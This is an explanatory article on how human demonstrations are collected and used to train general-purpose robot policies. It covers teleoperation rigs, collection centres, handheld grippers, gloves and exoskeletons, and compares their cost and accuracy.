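# Human demonstration data for general-purpose robots: what it supplies, what it lacks and what it costs

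## How a robot learns from human demonstrations

Human demonstration data consists of recordings of people doing physical tasks, with their movements stored in a form that a robot can learn to copy. Most robots that have learned to handle objects did so from such recordings. Engineers use a collection of these recordings, called demonstrations, to train a policy, the model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. People give some demonstrations by steering a real robot while its sensors record (teleoperation). They give others without a robot, while holding a gripper or wearing gloves or a camera.

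The largest collections of demonstrations are used in the attempt to build general-purpose robots. The phrase goes back at least to 1954, when the inventor George Devol described "a more or less general purpose machine" in a patent application (History of Information, *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*). Devol's arm was general only in that a factory could retool and reprogram it. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (Generalist AI, 2026) describes a broader promise for a general robot model, that a person can walk up to a robot and "get it to do any task almost immediately".

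To count as general-purpose, a robot that folds shirts would have to fold shirts it has never seen, in homes it has never entered. It would also have to load a dishwasher when someone asks for that instead, and still do these tasks with arms of a different length. Progress on one of these abilities is weak evidence of progress on the others. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company Physical Intelligence's model folded T-shirts on a type of robot for which it had no laundry data, about as well as expert operators controlling that robot for the first time. Yet the paper also reports that earlier models often struggled to follow even instructions that were in their training data. Speed and reliability matter as well. A robot that succeeds with nineteen shirts in twenty but needs five minutes for each attempt folds about eleven shirts an hour.

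### From replayed motions to learned ones

Generalist AI traces the idea of robots copying people to the teach-by-guiding method in Devol's 1954 patent, where a person leads the arm through a motion and the machine replays it. Devol's robot, Unimate, started work at General Motors in 1961. Pure replay takes no account of what is in front of the robot, so it fails if a part lies a few centimetres out of place. Neural networks offered a way to make the motion depend on what the robot sees. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) presented a network that steered a van from camera and laser images, though it was trained on simulated roads. A later version, described in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from a person. It used each camera frame as the input and the driver's steering direction as the correct output, and it learned to follow a road in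 under five minutes. Learned handling of objects on a large scale came much later, with Google's *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022). According to the survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023), RT-1's training set contained over 130,000 recorded attempts at more than 700 tasks, collected with 13 robots over 17 months. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) trained a model that already understood images and text to output robot movements, and named this category vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

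### One shirt, two arms

A person can teach a two-armed robot a task, such as folding a shirt, by demonstrating it. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely copied rig for this. The person moves two small "leader" arms, and two larger "follower" arms mirror them. Fifty times a second, the system stores an observation and an action. The observation consists of images from four cameras and 14 joint readings, seven from each follower arm. The action is the 14 joint positions of the leader arms at that moment.

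Using the leader's positions instead of the follower's preserves information about force. When the operator presses a collar flat, the follower's gripper stops at the table while the leader moves slightly lower. The motor controller pushes harder as that gap widens, so the leader's position records how hard the operator meant to press.

An episode is one recorded attempt at a task from start to finish. A one-minute episode of folding yields 3,000 pairs of observation and action. Zhao and colleagues recorded only 50 episodes of 8 to 14 seconds each for most of their tasks, including slotting a battery into a remote control. Their policy inserted the battery in 96% of trials, but it threaded a velcro cable tie in only 20%, even after training on 100 episodes.

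Training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation goes by the name of behaviour cloning. Write $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $a_t$ for the action the person took, and $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of all recorded pairs. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every possible action given an observation, and training looks for

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

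Training searches the policies the network can express for the one that makes the person's actual movements most probable. In an older, simpler variant, the network outputs a single action, and training minimises the squared distance between that action and the person's.

The sum in the formula grows as the policy's output gets closer to the person's movements in the recorded situations. It does not measure whether the robot folds the shirt, so testing that requires running the robot. During a run, small errors can carry the robot into situations that no demonstrator recorded.

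### Predicting a run of actions

A policy that follows the formula literally chooses one action per observation, which works badly for fine manipulation. Zhao and colleagues had the policy predict the next $k$ actions, which they called an action chunk, from one observation, and varied $k$ on two simulated tasks. Average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, or two seconds of movement. Longer chunks did slightly worse because a robot cannot react to a slipping sleeve while executing a chunk. Current systems compromise by executing only part of each chunk. The π0.7 model predicts 50 steps, executes 15 or 25, and then predicts again.

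Action chunking is used universally, but why it helps so much is not fully settled. Human pauses are part of the explanation. A person who has just pinched a collar may hold still for a moment to check the grip. The camera views at the start and end of the pause are nearly identical, so a policy given only the current view cannot determine whether to move. It learns to assign some probability to waiting and some to moving, and the robot may hesitate where the person did not, or freeze. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in demonstrations of opening a drawer, at the point where the hand reaches the handle and must change direction.

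The two usual explanations for why chunking helps are that a chunk keeps successive movements consistent, and that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to accumulate. Lazzati and colleagues tested both with a policy that has neither property. It makes a new decision at every step, but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On a suite of 90 simulated tasks, the single-step policy succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, the chunked policy in 89.2%, and the delayed policy in 94.0%. So on those tasks the gain came from using an older observation. People act on what they saw a moment ago, and an older observation also contains less of the robot's accumulated drift.

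That cannot be the full explanation, because on a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, the delayed policy succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the chunked policy. Choosing the length of the delay at random at every step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. The authors conclude that a chunked policy behaves like a group of predictors that each use an observation of a different age, so their errors partly cancel. A theoretical paper, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), adds that chunks can keep the feedback loop between the robot and its surroundings stable, which limits how fast errors grow.

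### Several good ways to move

Suppose one demonstrator folds a shirt's left sleeve first and another folds the right sleeve first. Either order works, but a policy that minimises squared distance to both demonstrators' actions will aim somewhere between the sleeves. In the simplest case, if half the recorded actions are $-1$ and half are $+1$, the single guess that minimises squared distance is 0, an action no demonstrator took.

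Flow matching avoids this by building the action up gradually from random noise. During training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk $a$, draws noise $z$ of the same size, and blends them in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1. The network $b_\theta$ sees the blend and the observation $o$, and learns the direction from the noise to the demonstrated action:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\| b_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, o) - (a - z) \big\|^2, \qquad x_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau) z.$$

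When the robot runs, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in a few small steps (five in π0.7) until it reaches a clean chunk. In the example with $-1$ and $+1$, the first step points towards the average, because pure noise doesn't show which action the person chose. As the share of signal in the blend grows, a point on the positive side almost certainly came from $+1$, so the direction there points to $+1$. A start at 0.3 therefore ends at $+1$, a start at $-0.3$ ends at $-1$, and only a start at exactly 0 ends in the middle. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) brought a closely related method, diffusion, to robot control. Diffusion also begins with random noise and removes it in a series of steps. The paper illustrates this with a robot that has to push a T-shaped block and can go round it on either side. Different random starts led the robot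 to different sides, and it kept to one side within each run.

The best test of this explanation so far went against it. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies with plain regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network design for both. Regression did about as well on nearly all of them, and flow did better only on a few tasks that demand high precision. Even on the T-block task, the actions sampled from the flow policy at a symmetrical position all went to one side, and replacing a single sample with the average of 64 lowered success only from 97% to 95%. On the tool-hanging task, flow succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%, but flow still led, by a smaller margin, when the training data came from a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given situation. Pan and colleagues attribute flow's advantage to gradual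 refinement combined with noise in training, rather than to the ability to represent several options.

Benchmark data is fairly uniform, though, and the sleeve problem should be worst in huge collections from many operators. Flow matching does not seem to be enough for those. Ai and colleagues use it in their model but still warn that naive training on such a mixture averages different strategies together. To keep the strategies apart, they label each episode for speed and quality.

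### What text and images contribute

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. To make the model output movements, Brohan and colleagues divided each dimension of the RT-2 robot's motion into 256 intervals and wrote every action as a short string of integers, which the model could produce the same way it produces words. They continued training on web data alongside the robot data so that the model would retain what it had already learned. A VLA also takes a written instruction, so in the notation above the policy becomes $\pi(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, c)$, the probability of the next $H$ actions given recent observations and a prompt $c$ such as "fold the blue shirt".

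On tasks from its robot data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, it succeeded about twice as often. It could also follow instructions that had no counterpart in the robot data, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or putting a strawberry into the bowl with similar fruit. Brohan and colleagues state that web training gave it no new motions, only new ways to use the physical skills in the robot data. For the shirt, a VLA can learn from web data what a sleeve is and which of two garments is blue, but it needs recordings of someone pulling fabric to learn how far to pull before the fabric slips.

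The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, was also slow, issuing only one to three commands a second. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) added a separate module to a smaller vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. The module produces action chunks by flow matching, which allowed up to 50 commands a second. π0 followed instructions far better than a version that did not start from a web-trained model, but that version was also much smaller, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of web training. Generalist AI, by contrast, describes its models as trained from the ground up on physical experience.

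### Pretraining and post-training

Black and colleagues also describe the two-stage training that most of the field now uses. The first stage, pretraining, uses data that is as broad as possible. For π0, this was over 10,000 hours of robot data, mostly the company's own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. The second stage, post-training, uses a small, carefully chosen dataset for one task, ranging from 5 hours for the simplest tasks to 100 or more for the hardest.

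Training uses both kinds of data because each supplies something the other lacks. Careful demonstrations of folding show a consistent and fluent method but hardly any dropped sleeves, so a policy trained on them alone has few examples of how to pick one up. The broad data is full of fumbles and recoveries, and a policy trained only on that will fumble too. In tests on new tasks, π0 with pretraining sometimes scored twice as high as the same network trained on the task data alone. Its advantage over rival methods could shrink as task data grew. On the task of putting a plastic container into a microwave, π0 was clearly ahead after one hour of task data and roughly level after five.

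More recent models need less task-specific training. GEN-1.5, Generalist AI's model of August 2026, reached 83% average success on ten tasks after ten training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task. With a single demonstration in its input and no further training, it reached 59%. The tasks were short and simple, such as unzipping a pouch. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, with no task-specific training, matched specialised versions of their earlier models on making espresso and folding laundry. If these results hold for harder work, pretraining will matter even more, which would favour whoever can collect the most and the broadest data.

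### No web of robot data

Language models could be trained on text that people had already written for other reasons. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text, and notes that robotics has no equivalent stock. Text also needs little preparation, because a program can turn any passage into a training exercise by hiding the next word. A robot's exercise needs an observation paired with the action that followed, and almost nobody records their actions in daily life. The web has plenty of videos of people folding shirts, but they don't record joint angles or finger pressure. Human hands also differ from a gripper in shape, movement and sense of touch, a mismatch known as the embodiment gap. To produce the 10,000 hours of data behind π0, people had to steer robots through the tasks.

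## Teleoperation: recording a person who steers the robot

In a teleoperation session, the operator repeats a short cycle many times, arranging the scene, steering the robot through the task, and then keeping or deleting the recording. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes how Fernando Flores does this at Encord, a San Francisco company that sells robot training data. Flores can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. He moves mechanical controllers, and the arms beside him lift the pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. Then he checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and starts again. If coffee spilled, he deletes the attempt.

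Resetting the scene also adds variety. A policy trained only on recordings with the mug in one place may learn to reach for that place, so Flores moves the mug and changes what stands around the coffee maker. For a desk-tidying task, a colleague scatters batteries, pens and scissors over the table before the next recording. Because of resets and operator mistakes, Zhao and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes to collect 10 to 20 minutes of recordings on ALOHA, their rig with leader and follower arms.

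While the robot moves, a computer records several streams of data. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), a dataset of household tasks on a humanoid robot, is a fairly full example. Each episode has video at 30 frames a second from a head camera and a camera on each wrist. It also has the positions of 29 joints and of each gripper, readings from a motion sensor, an estimate of how far the robot has travelled, and the commands it received. A written description and the calibration of each camera are included too. The streams need a common clock. If the video lagged behind the commands by a tenth of a second, a gripper moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel 2 centimetres in that time, and a policy could learn to close it 2 centimetres before the handle.

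### Steering joints, hands or fingers

Interfaces differ mainly in which part of the robot the operator controls.

| Interface | What reaches the robot | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leader arms (ALOHA, GELLO) | Every joint angle and the gripper opening | Touch, unless motors in the leader push back |
| VR headset with hand controllers | Position and angle of each hand, and the gripper opening | The posture of the arm, any feel for its limits, and touch |
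| Gloves | Positions of the fingers | An exact match between human and robot fingers, and usually touch |
| Exoskeletons | Joint angles of the operator's arms or whole body | Easy reuse with another robot |
| Phone in the hand | Position and angle of one hand | Arm posture, finger movements and touch |
| Phone on the wrist | Position and angle of one hand, and its finger positions | Arm posture and touch |

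Zhao and colleagues trace leader arms to at least 1953, when Central Research Laboratories built a version for handling hazardous material. The operator of a leader arm sets every joint directly, and the robot copies the angles. With a VR controller or a phone, the operator sets only the gripper's position and orientation. Software then has to calculate joint angles that put the gripper there, which is known as inverse kinematics.

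Rayyan, Gilles and Cui (2026), in *TeleDex*, show how this works with an ordinary phone. At the start, the program stores the pose (position and orientation) of the phone, $P_0$, and of the gripper, $G_0$. When the phone reaches a new pose $P$, the program sends the gripper to

$$G = G_0\,A\,P_0^{-1}P,$$

where $P_0^{-1}P$ is the phone's movement since the start, and $A$ is a fixed correction for the different axes of phone and robot. The operator can therefore begin from any comfortable position, and can scale the movement down for fine work. But the formula contains nothing about the elbow, so the software decides where that goes.

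As a result, the elbow can hit the other arm while the operator is watching the grippers. The arm can also approach a singularity, a posture such as full stretch in which the joints cannot move the gripper in at least one direction. Zhao and colleagues found that standard inverse kinematics often failed near singularities, and that fine work with their six-jointed arms often happened there.

*GELLO* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the calculation at low cost. It uses half-size copies of three common robot arms, built from 3D-printed parts and small motors. Each copy has the same joints in the same order as the real arm, so a program can send its joint angles straight to the robot. Sensors read these angles to within a tenth of a degree. The operator feels resistance when the copy nears a joint limit or a singularity, where the robot would also have difficulty.

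Wu and colleagues compared GELLO with VR controllers and with 3D mice, which are knobs that the user pushes and twists. Twelve people without training in teleoperation used each device to control two arms on five tasks. They succeeded in 92% of attempts with GELLO, 72% with VR and 63% with the mice. GELLO and VR tied on hanging a hat on a rack, which needs one arm, but GELLO was far ahead on folding a towel (92% against 58%) and plugging in a USB cable (83% against 50%). VR users made the two arms hit themselves or each other five times, while GELLO users did so once. Participants had only five minutes to practise with each device, and professional operators may well learn to watch the robot's elbow.

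Controlling a many-fingered hand takes more information than any of these devices transmit. Gloves or cameras can track the operator's fingers, and a program then looks for a similar pose for the robot's fingers, which usually have different lengths and joints. A camera fixed in the room loses sight of fingers when the hand turns. Rayyan and colleagues solve this by strapping a phone to the operator's wrist, where its front camera tracks 21 points on the hand.

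It is less clear how often a robot needs the extra fingers. Zhao and colleagues took 15 tasks, including picking up an egg and using a pipette, from promotional videos of the Shadow Teleoperation System, in which an operator wearing gloves drives two robot hands. They reproduced 14 with ALOHA's two-fingered grippers, in about the same time.

Exoskeletons fit around the operator's limbs, and some give force feedback. According to Wu and colleagues, they work well, but engineers usually design each one for a single robot.

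### The robot's own movements and its own view

According to Potter, the main advantage of teleoperation is that the data closely matches what the robot can do. If an operator commands a wrist angle that the arm cannot reach, the arm stops short and the operator has to find another way. The recording then shows a method that worked with that robot's reach, grip and motor lag.

Operators learn these limits by practice. TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a set of interviews with Chinese data collectors, includes an operator at the Beijing company Lingyu Intelligent who steers robots through a headset. She found that some movements fail forehand but work backhand because of the robot's limited range of motion. She also saw that policies copy even operators' incidental habits. She often snaps the empty gripper shut, and robots trained on the data now twitch their grippers in a similar way.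 Some of her colleagues start with their hands slightly too high, and the robots do too.

The images match as well, since they come from the cameras that the policy will use. However, the operator may see more than those cameras record, and the policy can't learn to use information that isn't in the recording. An ALOHA operator, for example, watches the table directly, with two eyes. This may partly explain why the ALOHA policy so often failed to thread the velcro cable tie. The tie was black, and Zhao and colleagues report that it barely stood out from the background in the images. A headset that shows only the robot's camera feed removes this mismatch but makes the operator's job harder.

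### Touch, delay and tired arms

Rudin (2026) argues in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development* that operators work slowly and make too many corrections because they have no sense of touch and only a poor sense of distance. Rudin runs Flexion, a company that trains humanoids in simulation, so he has an interest in the argument. But measurements by Rayyan and colleagues support him on speed. Seven first-time users controlled a robot hand through the wrist-mounted phone and took 74 seconds on average to make six pick-and-place movements, compared with 23 for a person using bare hands at a pace suited to teaching. Opening an egg carton and taking out its contents took 19 seconds, compared with 7 by hand. Practice would narrow the gap, since these users had just two minutes of it, but the recordings would still contain any slowness that remained.

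Adding touch has helped less than one might expect. Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation*, made GELLO's motors push back whenever the robot touched something:

$$\tau_{\text{leader}} = -k\,\tau_{\text{contact}}.$$

Here $\tau_{\text{contact}}$ is the torque that contact produces at the robot's joints, and $k$ sets how much of it the operator feels. If $k$ is too large, the arms begin to oscillate. Twenty volunteers wiped a whiteboard with and without this feedback and reported no significant difference in workload. Most had never used a robot, and those who noticed the feedback thought it was resistance to their control. The few with experience preferred the feedback.

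Recording the force had a clearer effect. Sujit and colleagues trained policies on 25 demonstrations per task, with and without the force readings as an input. With the readings, success rose from 62% to 93% at opening a real drawer and from 24% to 36% at wiping the whiteboard, but fell from 60% to 42% at placing a nut on a peg in simulation. The comparison tested the effect of giving force readings to the policy, so it doesn't show whether an operator who feels the contact gives better demonstrations.

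Delay also makes precise work harder. Zhao and colleagues tested its effect indirectly by reducing ALOHA's command rate from 50 a second to 5, so that the robot could be up to a fifth of a second behind the operator. Six participants then needed 33 seconds instead of 20 to thread a cable tie, and 16 instead of 10 to separate two plastic cups. Long-distance control adds more delay, and the network can fail. The operator at Lingyu Intelligent said the most maddening part of the job was bad connections and loose cables, which ruin recordings.

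The work is also tiring. She rests for 15 minutes after every 45, and her arms ache on tasks that keep them raised. Song Yu, who leads a collection team in Jiangsu, told TMTPost that some people cannot bear a half-kilogram headset for more than an hour, while others wear one all day. Several members of his team left because the headset made them dizzy. The weight of leader arms steadies the operator's hand but tires the operator's arm. Zhao and colleagues used rubber bands to carry part of that weight, which made sessions of more than half an hour possible.

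Teleoperated demonstrations closely match the robot they were recorded on, which becomes a drawback when the robot changes. *OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used general policies, including π0, need further training on a new robot, even one that looks or moves much like those in their training data. A company that redesigns its gripper may have to record new demonstrations.

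### From one laboratory's robots to strangers' homes

Pooling existing datasets was an early answer to this problem. While Google had recorded the RT-1 data on its own robots, Open X-Embodiment, released in 2023, combined more than 60 datasets from many laboratories. Claru's *Humanoid Robot Training Data*, a data vendor's overview, puts the total at over a million episodes from 22 kinds of robot. But Ji and colleagues found that four kinds of robot supply over 85% of the real episodes, and that most of the component datasets show one robot in one fixed setting. A policy trained on such data can easily confuse features of the robot with features of the room.

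By Claru's count, DROID has 76,000 episodes from 564 scenes, all recorded with the same model of arm on a fixed base. AgiBot World also used one model of robot but is much larger. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes over a million episodes of 217 tasks, which operators recorded on more than 100 of these two-armed robots in five types of setting.

OpenDriveLab, which helped build AgiBot World, also compared it with the pooled data in Open X-Embodiment. Pretraining on an early 236-hour release of AgiBot World gave a higher success rate than pretraining on Open X-Embodiment's roughly 2,000 hours. OpenDriveLab credits the quality of the recordings, but some of the difference could come from a closer match between the robots in the data and the robot in the test.

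None of these collections involved much walking. A humanoid has 30 to 50 or more joints, compared with six or seven for a typical arm, and it can fall over. *Humanoid Everyday* (2025) recorded 10,300 episodes that include walking and interaction with people, with touch and laser depth readings as well as video. HIW-500 followed in June 2026 with over 500 hours. Its operators steered the whole body of a Unitree G1 humanoid in real homes in Southeast Asia, where the robot restocked fridges, swept floors, hung up keys and assembled a children's table. Its publishers divided the episodes into more than 148,000 labelled steps. BitRobot offers the set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, as raw recordings and in a format ready for training.

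In *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, Shi, Peng and colleagues argue that hardware and safety limits confine teleoperation to the laboratory. HIW-500 shows that teleoperation is possible elsewhere, but someone has to bring a humanoid into every home, and its 500 hours are few compared with the 10,000 used to train π0. In *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (Zhang, 2026), the director of one Beijing centre says it has delivered nearly 30,000 hours.

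### Inside a collection centre

The Beijing site belongs to the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, covers nearly 6,000 square metres and has more than 150 robots in 40 configurations. Operators work in over 30 mock settings, including homes, shops, factories and clinics. Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026) adds that a motion-capture studio sets the standard for how precise and smooth the robots' movements should be. The centre has published part of its output as RoboMIND, a set of more than 300,000 two-armed episodes covering over 700 tasks. China has more than 40 such state-owned sites, according to the Miami Herald.

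People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) reports that a centre in Wuhan with only 40 trainers produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day. That is more than 500 per trainer, or about one a minute over an eight-hour day. The Lingyu operator can record 200 episodes of an easy task in an afternoon, while a hard task, such as stuffing a soft pillow into its case, may take her a week. So Wuhan's pieces are probably very short, or staff cut each recording into several. Episode counts from different centres are therefore hard to compare, and hours are a somewhat better measure.

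New operators need little preparation. Lingyu tests applicants' coordination on a robot at the interview and trains them for two or three days. Data quality then depends on how the recordings are checked. In Wuhan, staff review, clean and annotate recordings before any model trains on them. AgiBot World's team also trained a policy on a small batch of data, watched where it failed on a robot and changed the collection procedure accordingly. A reviewer watching videos can spot a dropped cup but might not notice that every operator approaches the cup from the same side. That gap becomes obvious when the policy fails with the cup facing the other way. Operators also contribute to the procedure. The Lingyu operator suggests an easier step when a prescribed one feels awkward on the robot.

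Operators can steer robots remotely. Tutor Intelligence runs 100 robot arms in Watertown, Massachusetts, and the people who steer them work in Boston, Mexico and the Philippines. But every hour of data still occupies a robot for at least an hour. Some collectors have started to record people working without a robot. In another part of Encord's test site, people in smart glasses sort plastic plates by hand, and Song's team in Jiangsu now works mostly with wearable cameras and takes on few teleoperation projects.

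## Recording people without a robot

A person wearing smart glasses while sorting plates produces a video of two hands, which a robot arm cannot execute directly. To turn the video into a demonstration, software must work out where each hand was, how far it was open, and which robot movements would have the same effect. In teleoperation, the robot's own joint sensors supply most of this information. Without a robot, all of it must be estimated, and the policy learns to copy the errors in those estimates along with the person's skill.

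### A gripper in the hand

When people record demonstrations with a handheld robot gripper, applying the recordings to a robot takes less guesswork. The best-known such gripper is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which Chi, Xu and colleagues published in 2024. The user pulls a trigger to close two fingers, while a wide-angle camera on the gripper films the fingers and whatever they touch. If the robot has the same fingers and camera, its view during the task resembles the recordings.

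The camera also tracks the gripper's position. Software picks out fixed features in the video, such as the corner of a table, and calculates the camera's movement from how they shift in the image, a technique called SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping). *HiFi-UMI* (2026), which presents a more accurate device from the company Simple AI, reports that SLAM loses track when the camera faces a blank surface or moves fast enough to blur the image, and that small errors add up to drift over a long recording. In two-handed tasks, UMI also has to infer the distance between the grippers from objects that both cameras happen to see.

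Simple AI's device moves the tracking to the head, which moves less than the hands. A pair of cameras on the head tracks its own path through the room and watches a patterned cube on each hand. Write $H$ for the head's pose in the room, and $L$ and $R$ for the poses of the left and right hands as the head cameras see them. The hands' poses in the room are then $HL$ and $HR$, and the right hand's pose relative to the left is

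$$(HL)^{-1}(HR) = L^{-1}R.$$

The head's pose cancels out when calculating the distance between the hands, so errors in tracking the head don't affect that distance. Drift also does less harm because the policy learns each future pose relative to the current one, $T_t^{-1}T_{t+h}$, which cancels any error that shifts the whole path equally. The remaining error is about 3 millimetres in a typical workspace, compared with about 6 for UMI and 10 for FastUMI, a simplified version, though each figure comes from a different test.

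Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, use a cheaper design, a 3D-printed gripper with an iPhone attached. The phone's built-in tracking records the gripper's position. Software outlines both fingers in each video frame and measures the distance between them to find how far the gripper is open. This shows where the fingers stopped but not how hard they pressed. Teleoperation with leader arms preserves some information about force in the difference between the leader's and follower's positions, but a handheld gripper has no follower.

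The last step is inverse kinematics, as with a VR controller, but no operator watches the arm and corrects it when it runs out of reach. Simple AI therefore replays each recording on a simulated copy of the target robot and discards any that the robot cannot follow. This check would have to be repeated for a different arm. About 2% of recordings fail it, and another 2% fail earlier, during tracking.

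### Gloves, glasses and a wearable arm

A motion-capture glove measures how the fingers bend, so a separate tracker has to supply the position of the wrist. To match the robot's fingers to the wearer's, a program commonly searches for the joint angles $q$ that bring the robot's fingertips closest to the person's:

$$\min_q \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big\| f_i(q) - p_i \big\|^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of the person's $i$-th fingertip relative to the wrist, and $f_i(q)$ is where the robot's fingertip would be. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues, in *EgoVerse*, do something similar for a Unitree G1 humanoid, although their hand positions come from cameras. They specify five points per hand, and a solver converts these into commands for a hand with six controllable joints. Five points have 15 coordinates, and six joints cannot match them all in general, so the result is a compromise.

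Fitting the robot's motion to a different body in this way is called retargeting. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SuperSuit* that a policy learns retargeting errors as if they were part of the task. A consistent error, such as a thumb that always lands a few millimetres short of the object, does not average out over many episodes as random noise tends to.

With a worn camera, even the hand's position is an estimate from images. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *HumanEgo*, recorded people in Meta's Aria glasses, whose software locates 21 points on each hand. To convert a hand into a two-fingered gripper, they place the gripper midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger, and set its opening to

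$$g = \frac{\lVert p_{\text{thumb}} - p_{\text{index}} \rVert - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here $d_{\min}$ and $d_{\max}$ are the distances between that person's fingertips when the hand is closed and fully open. The gripper's orientation is less straightforward. A line between the fingertips would show which way the gripper should face, but the fingertips meet in a pinch, so the line shrinks to almost nothing just as the hand grasps the object. Wang and colleagues use the knuckles at the base of the thumb and index finger instead, because these stay apart.

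The head moves too, and a nod could look like a movement of the hand. Punamiya and colleagues correct for this by expressing all the hand's future positions from the viewpoint of the camera at the current moment:

$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\,T_{t+i}\,p_{t+i}.$$

Here $T$ is the camera's pose in the room and $p$ is the hand's pose as the camera sees it.

Depth is a larger source of error. Wang and colleagues used four hand trackers to process the same recordings of people putting a croissant on a plate. The policy trained with the glasses' own tracker, which compares the views of two cameras, succeeded in 95% of attempts. Policies trained with three single-camera trackers succeeded in 45%, 32.5% and 0%. A single camera cannot easily distinguish a small hand nearby from a large one further away, and these trackers misjudged the distance by 5 to 11 centimetres. Steadiness also mattered, since the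 two better single-camera trackers were equally accurate about the shape of the hand, but the one whose estimates jumped around less gave the higher success rate. Unless single-camera tracking improves, a cheap phone on a head strap may therefore record plenty of video but provide inaccurate action data.

Chen and colleagues avoid most of the retargeting with an exoskeleton, SuperSuit, whose arm joints match the robot's one to one. The wearer can use it to steer the robot or do the task directly while the robot stands idle, and the suit records the same kinds of command either way. If a joint sensor has a wrong zero point, every reading is off by the same amount. To cancel this error, the policy learns the change from the current joint angle instead of the angle itself. In a crate-stacking test, the policy succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts when it learned changes in angle and in 1 of 20 when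 it learned the angles themselves. The suit's structure also flexes under load, which causes errors that this method does not cancel.

SuperSuit's robot has a wheeled base, and a tracker on the suit can record a standing person's slight sway as driving. The software therefore filters out forward and sideways speeds below 3 centimetres a second. Crate stacking succeeded 8 times in 20 with the filter and 6 without it, a difference too small to prove that the filter helps.

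### Levine's case against substitutes

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued in his 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* that this kind of engineering cannot make up for missing robot data. Handheld grippers, videos of people and simulators are all substitutes, and each requires an engineer to decide what in the substitute corresponds to what on the robot. In Levine's account, a policy benefits only where that correspondence holds and where it cannot distinguish the substitute from robot data. More capable models are better at distinguishing the two, so the useful overlap shrinks. An engineer can hide the differences, for example by erasing human arms from the video, but this also removes information the model could have used. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to robot data. His company has invested heavily in robot data, so he has a commercial interest in the question,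 as Rudin does on the other side.

The argument can be tested. If it is right, policies trained on substitutes alone should do worse than policies trained on robot data, and the gap should widen with stronger models. Hiding the differences between the two kinds of data should also hurt performance. A reader replied under the essay that the practical question is how much real data a robot needs.

### Ten robot episodes in 110

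SuperSuit allows a fairly direct comparison of data recorded with and without the robot, because the same person can record the same task both ways. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, on different mixtures of 110 episodes per task. The tasks were putting a tripod and a connector in a box, collecting scattered blocks, and stacking a crate.

With 110 teleoperated episodes, the policy succeeded in 85%, 65% and 40% of attempts at the three tasks. With 110 robot-free episodes, the rates fell to 35%, 10% and 5%, as Levine would predict. But a mixture of 10 teleoperated and 100 robot-free episodes reached 85%, 60% and 40%, while the 10 teleoperated episodes alone reached 10%, 0% and 0%. So the policy learned most of the skill from the robot-free recordings but could not use it well without a few examples from the robot.

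Robot-free recording was also more than twice as fast, at 32.5 crate-stacking episodes an hour compared with 13.2 when the same suit steered the robot. Combining these rates with the success rates for datasets of different sizes shows the saving more clearly. Each mixed dataset in the table contains 10 teleoperated episodes.

| Crate-stacking episodes | Teleoperated: collection time | Teleoperated: success | Mixed: collection time | Mixed: success |
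|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.5 hours | 20% | 2.3 hours | 15% |
| 110 | 8 hours | 40% | 4 hours | 40% |
| 210 | 16 hours | 60% | 7 hours | 55% |
| 410 | 31 hours | 75% | 13 hours | 65% |

Comparing 13 hours with 31 slightly overstates the mixture's advantage, because the 31 hours also produced a somewhat better policy, at least nominally. For a similar success rate, the mixture took roughly half the time. The robot was needed for less than one of the 13 hours.

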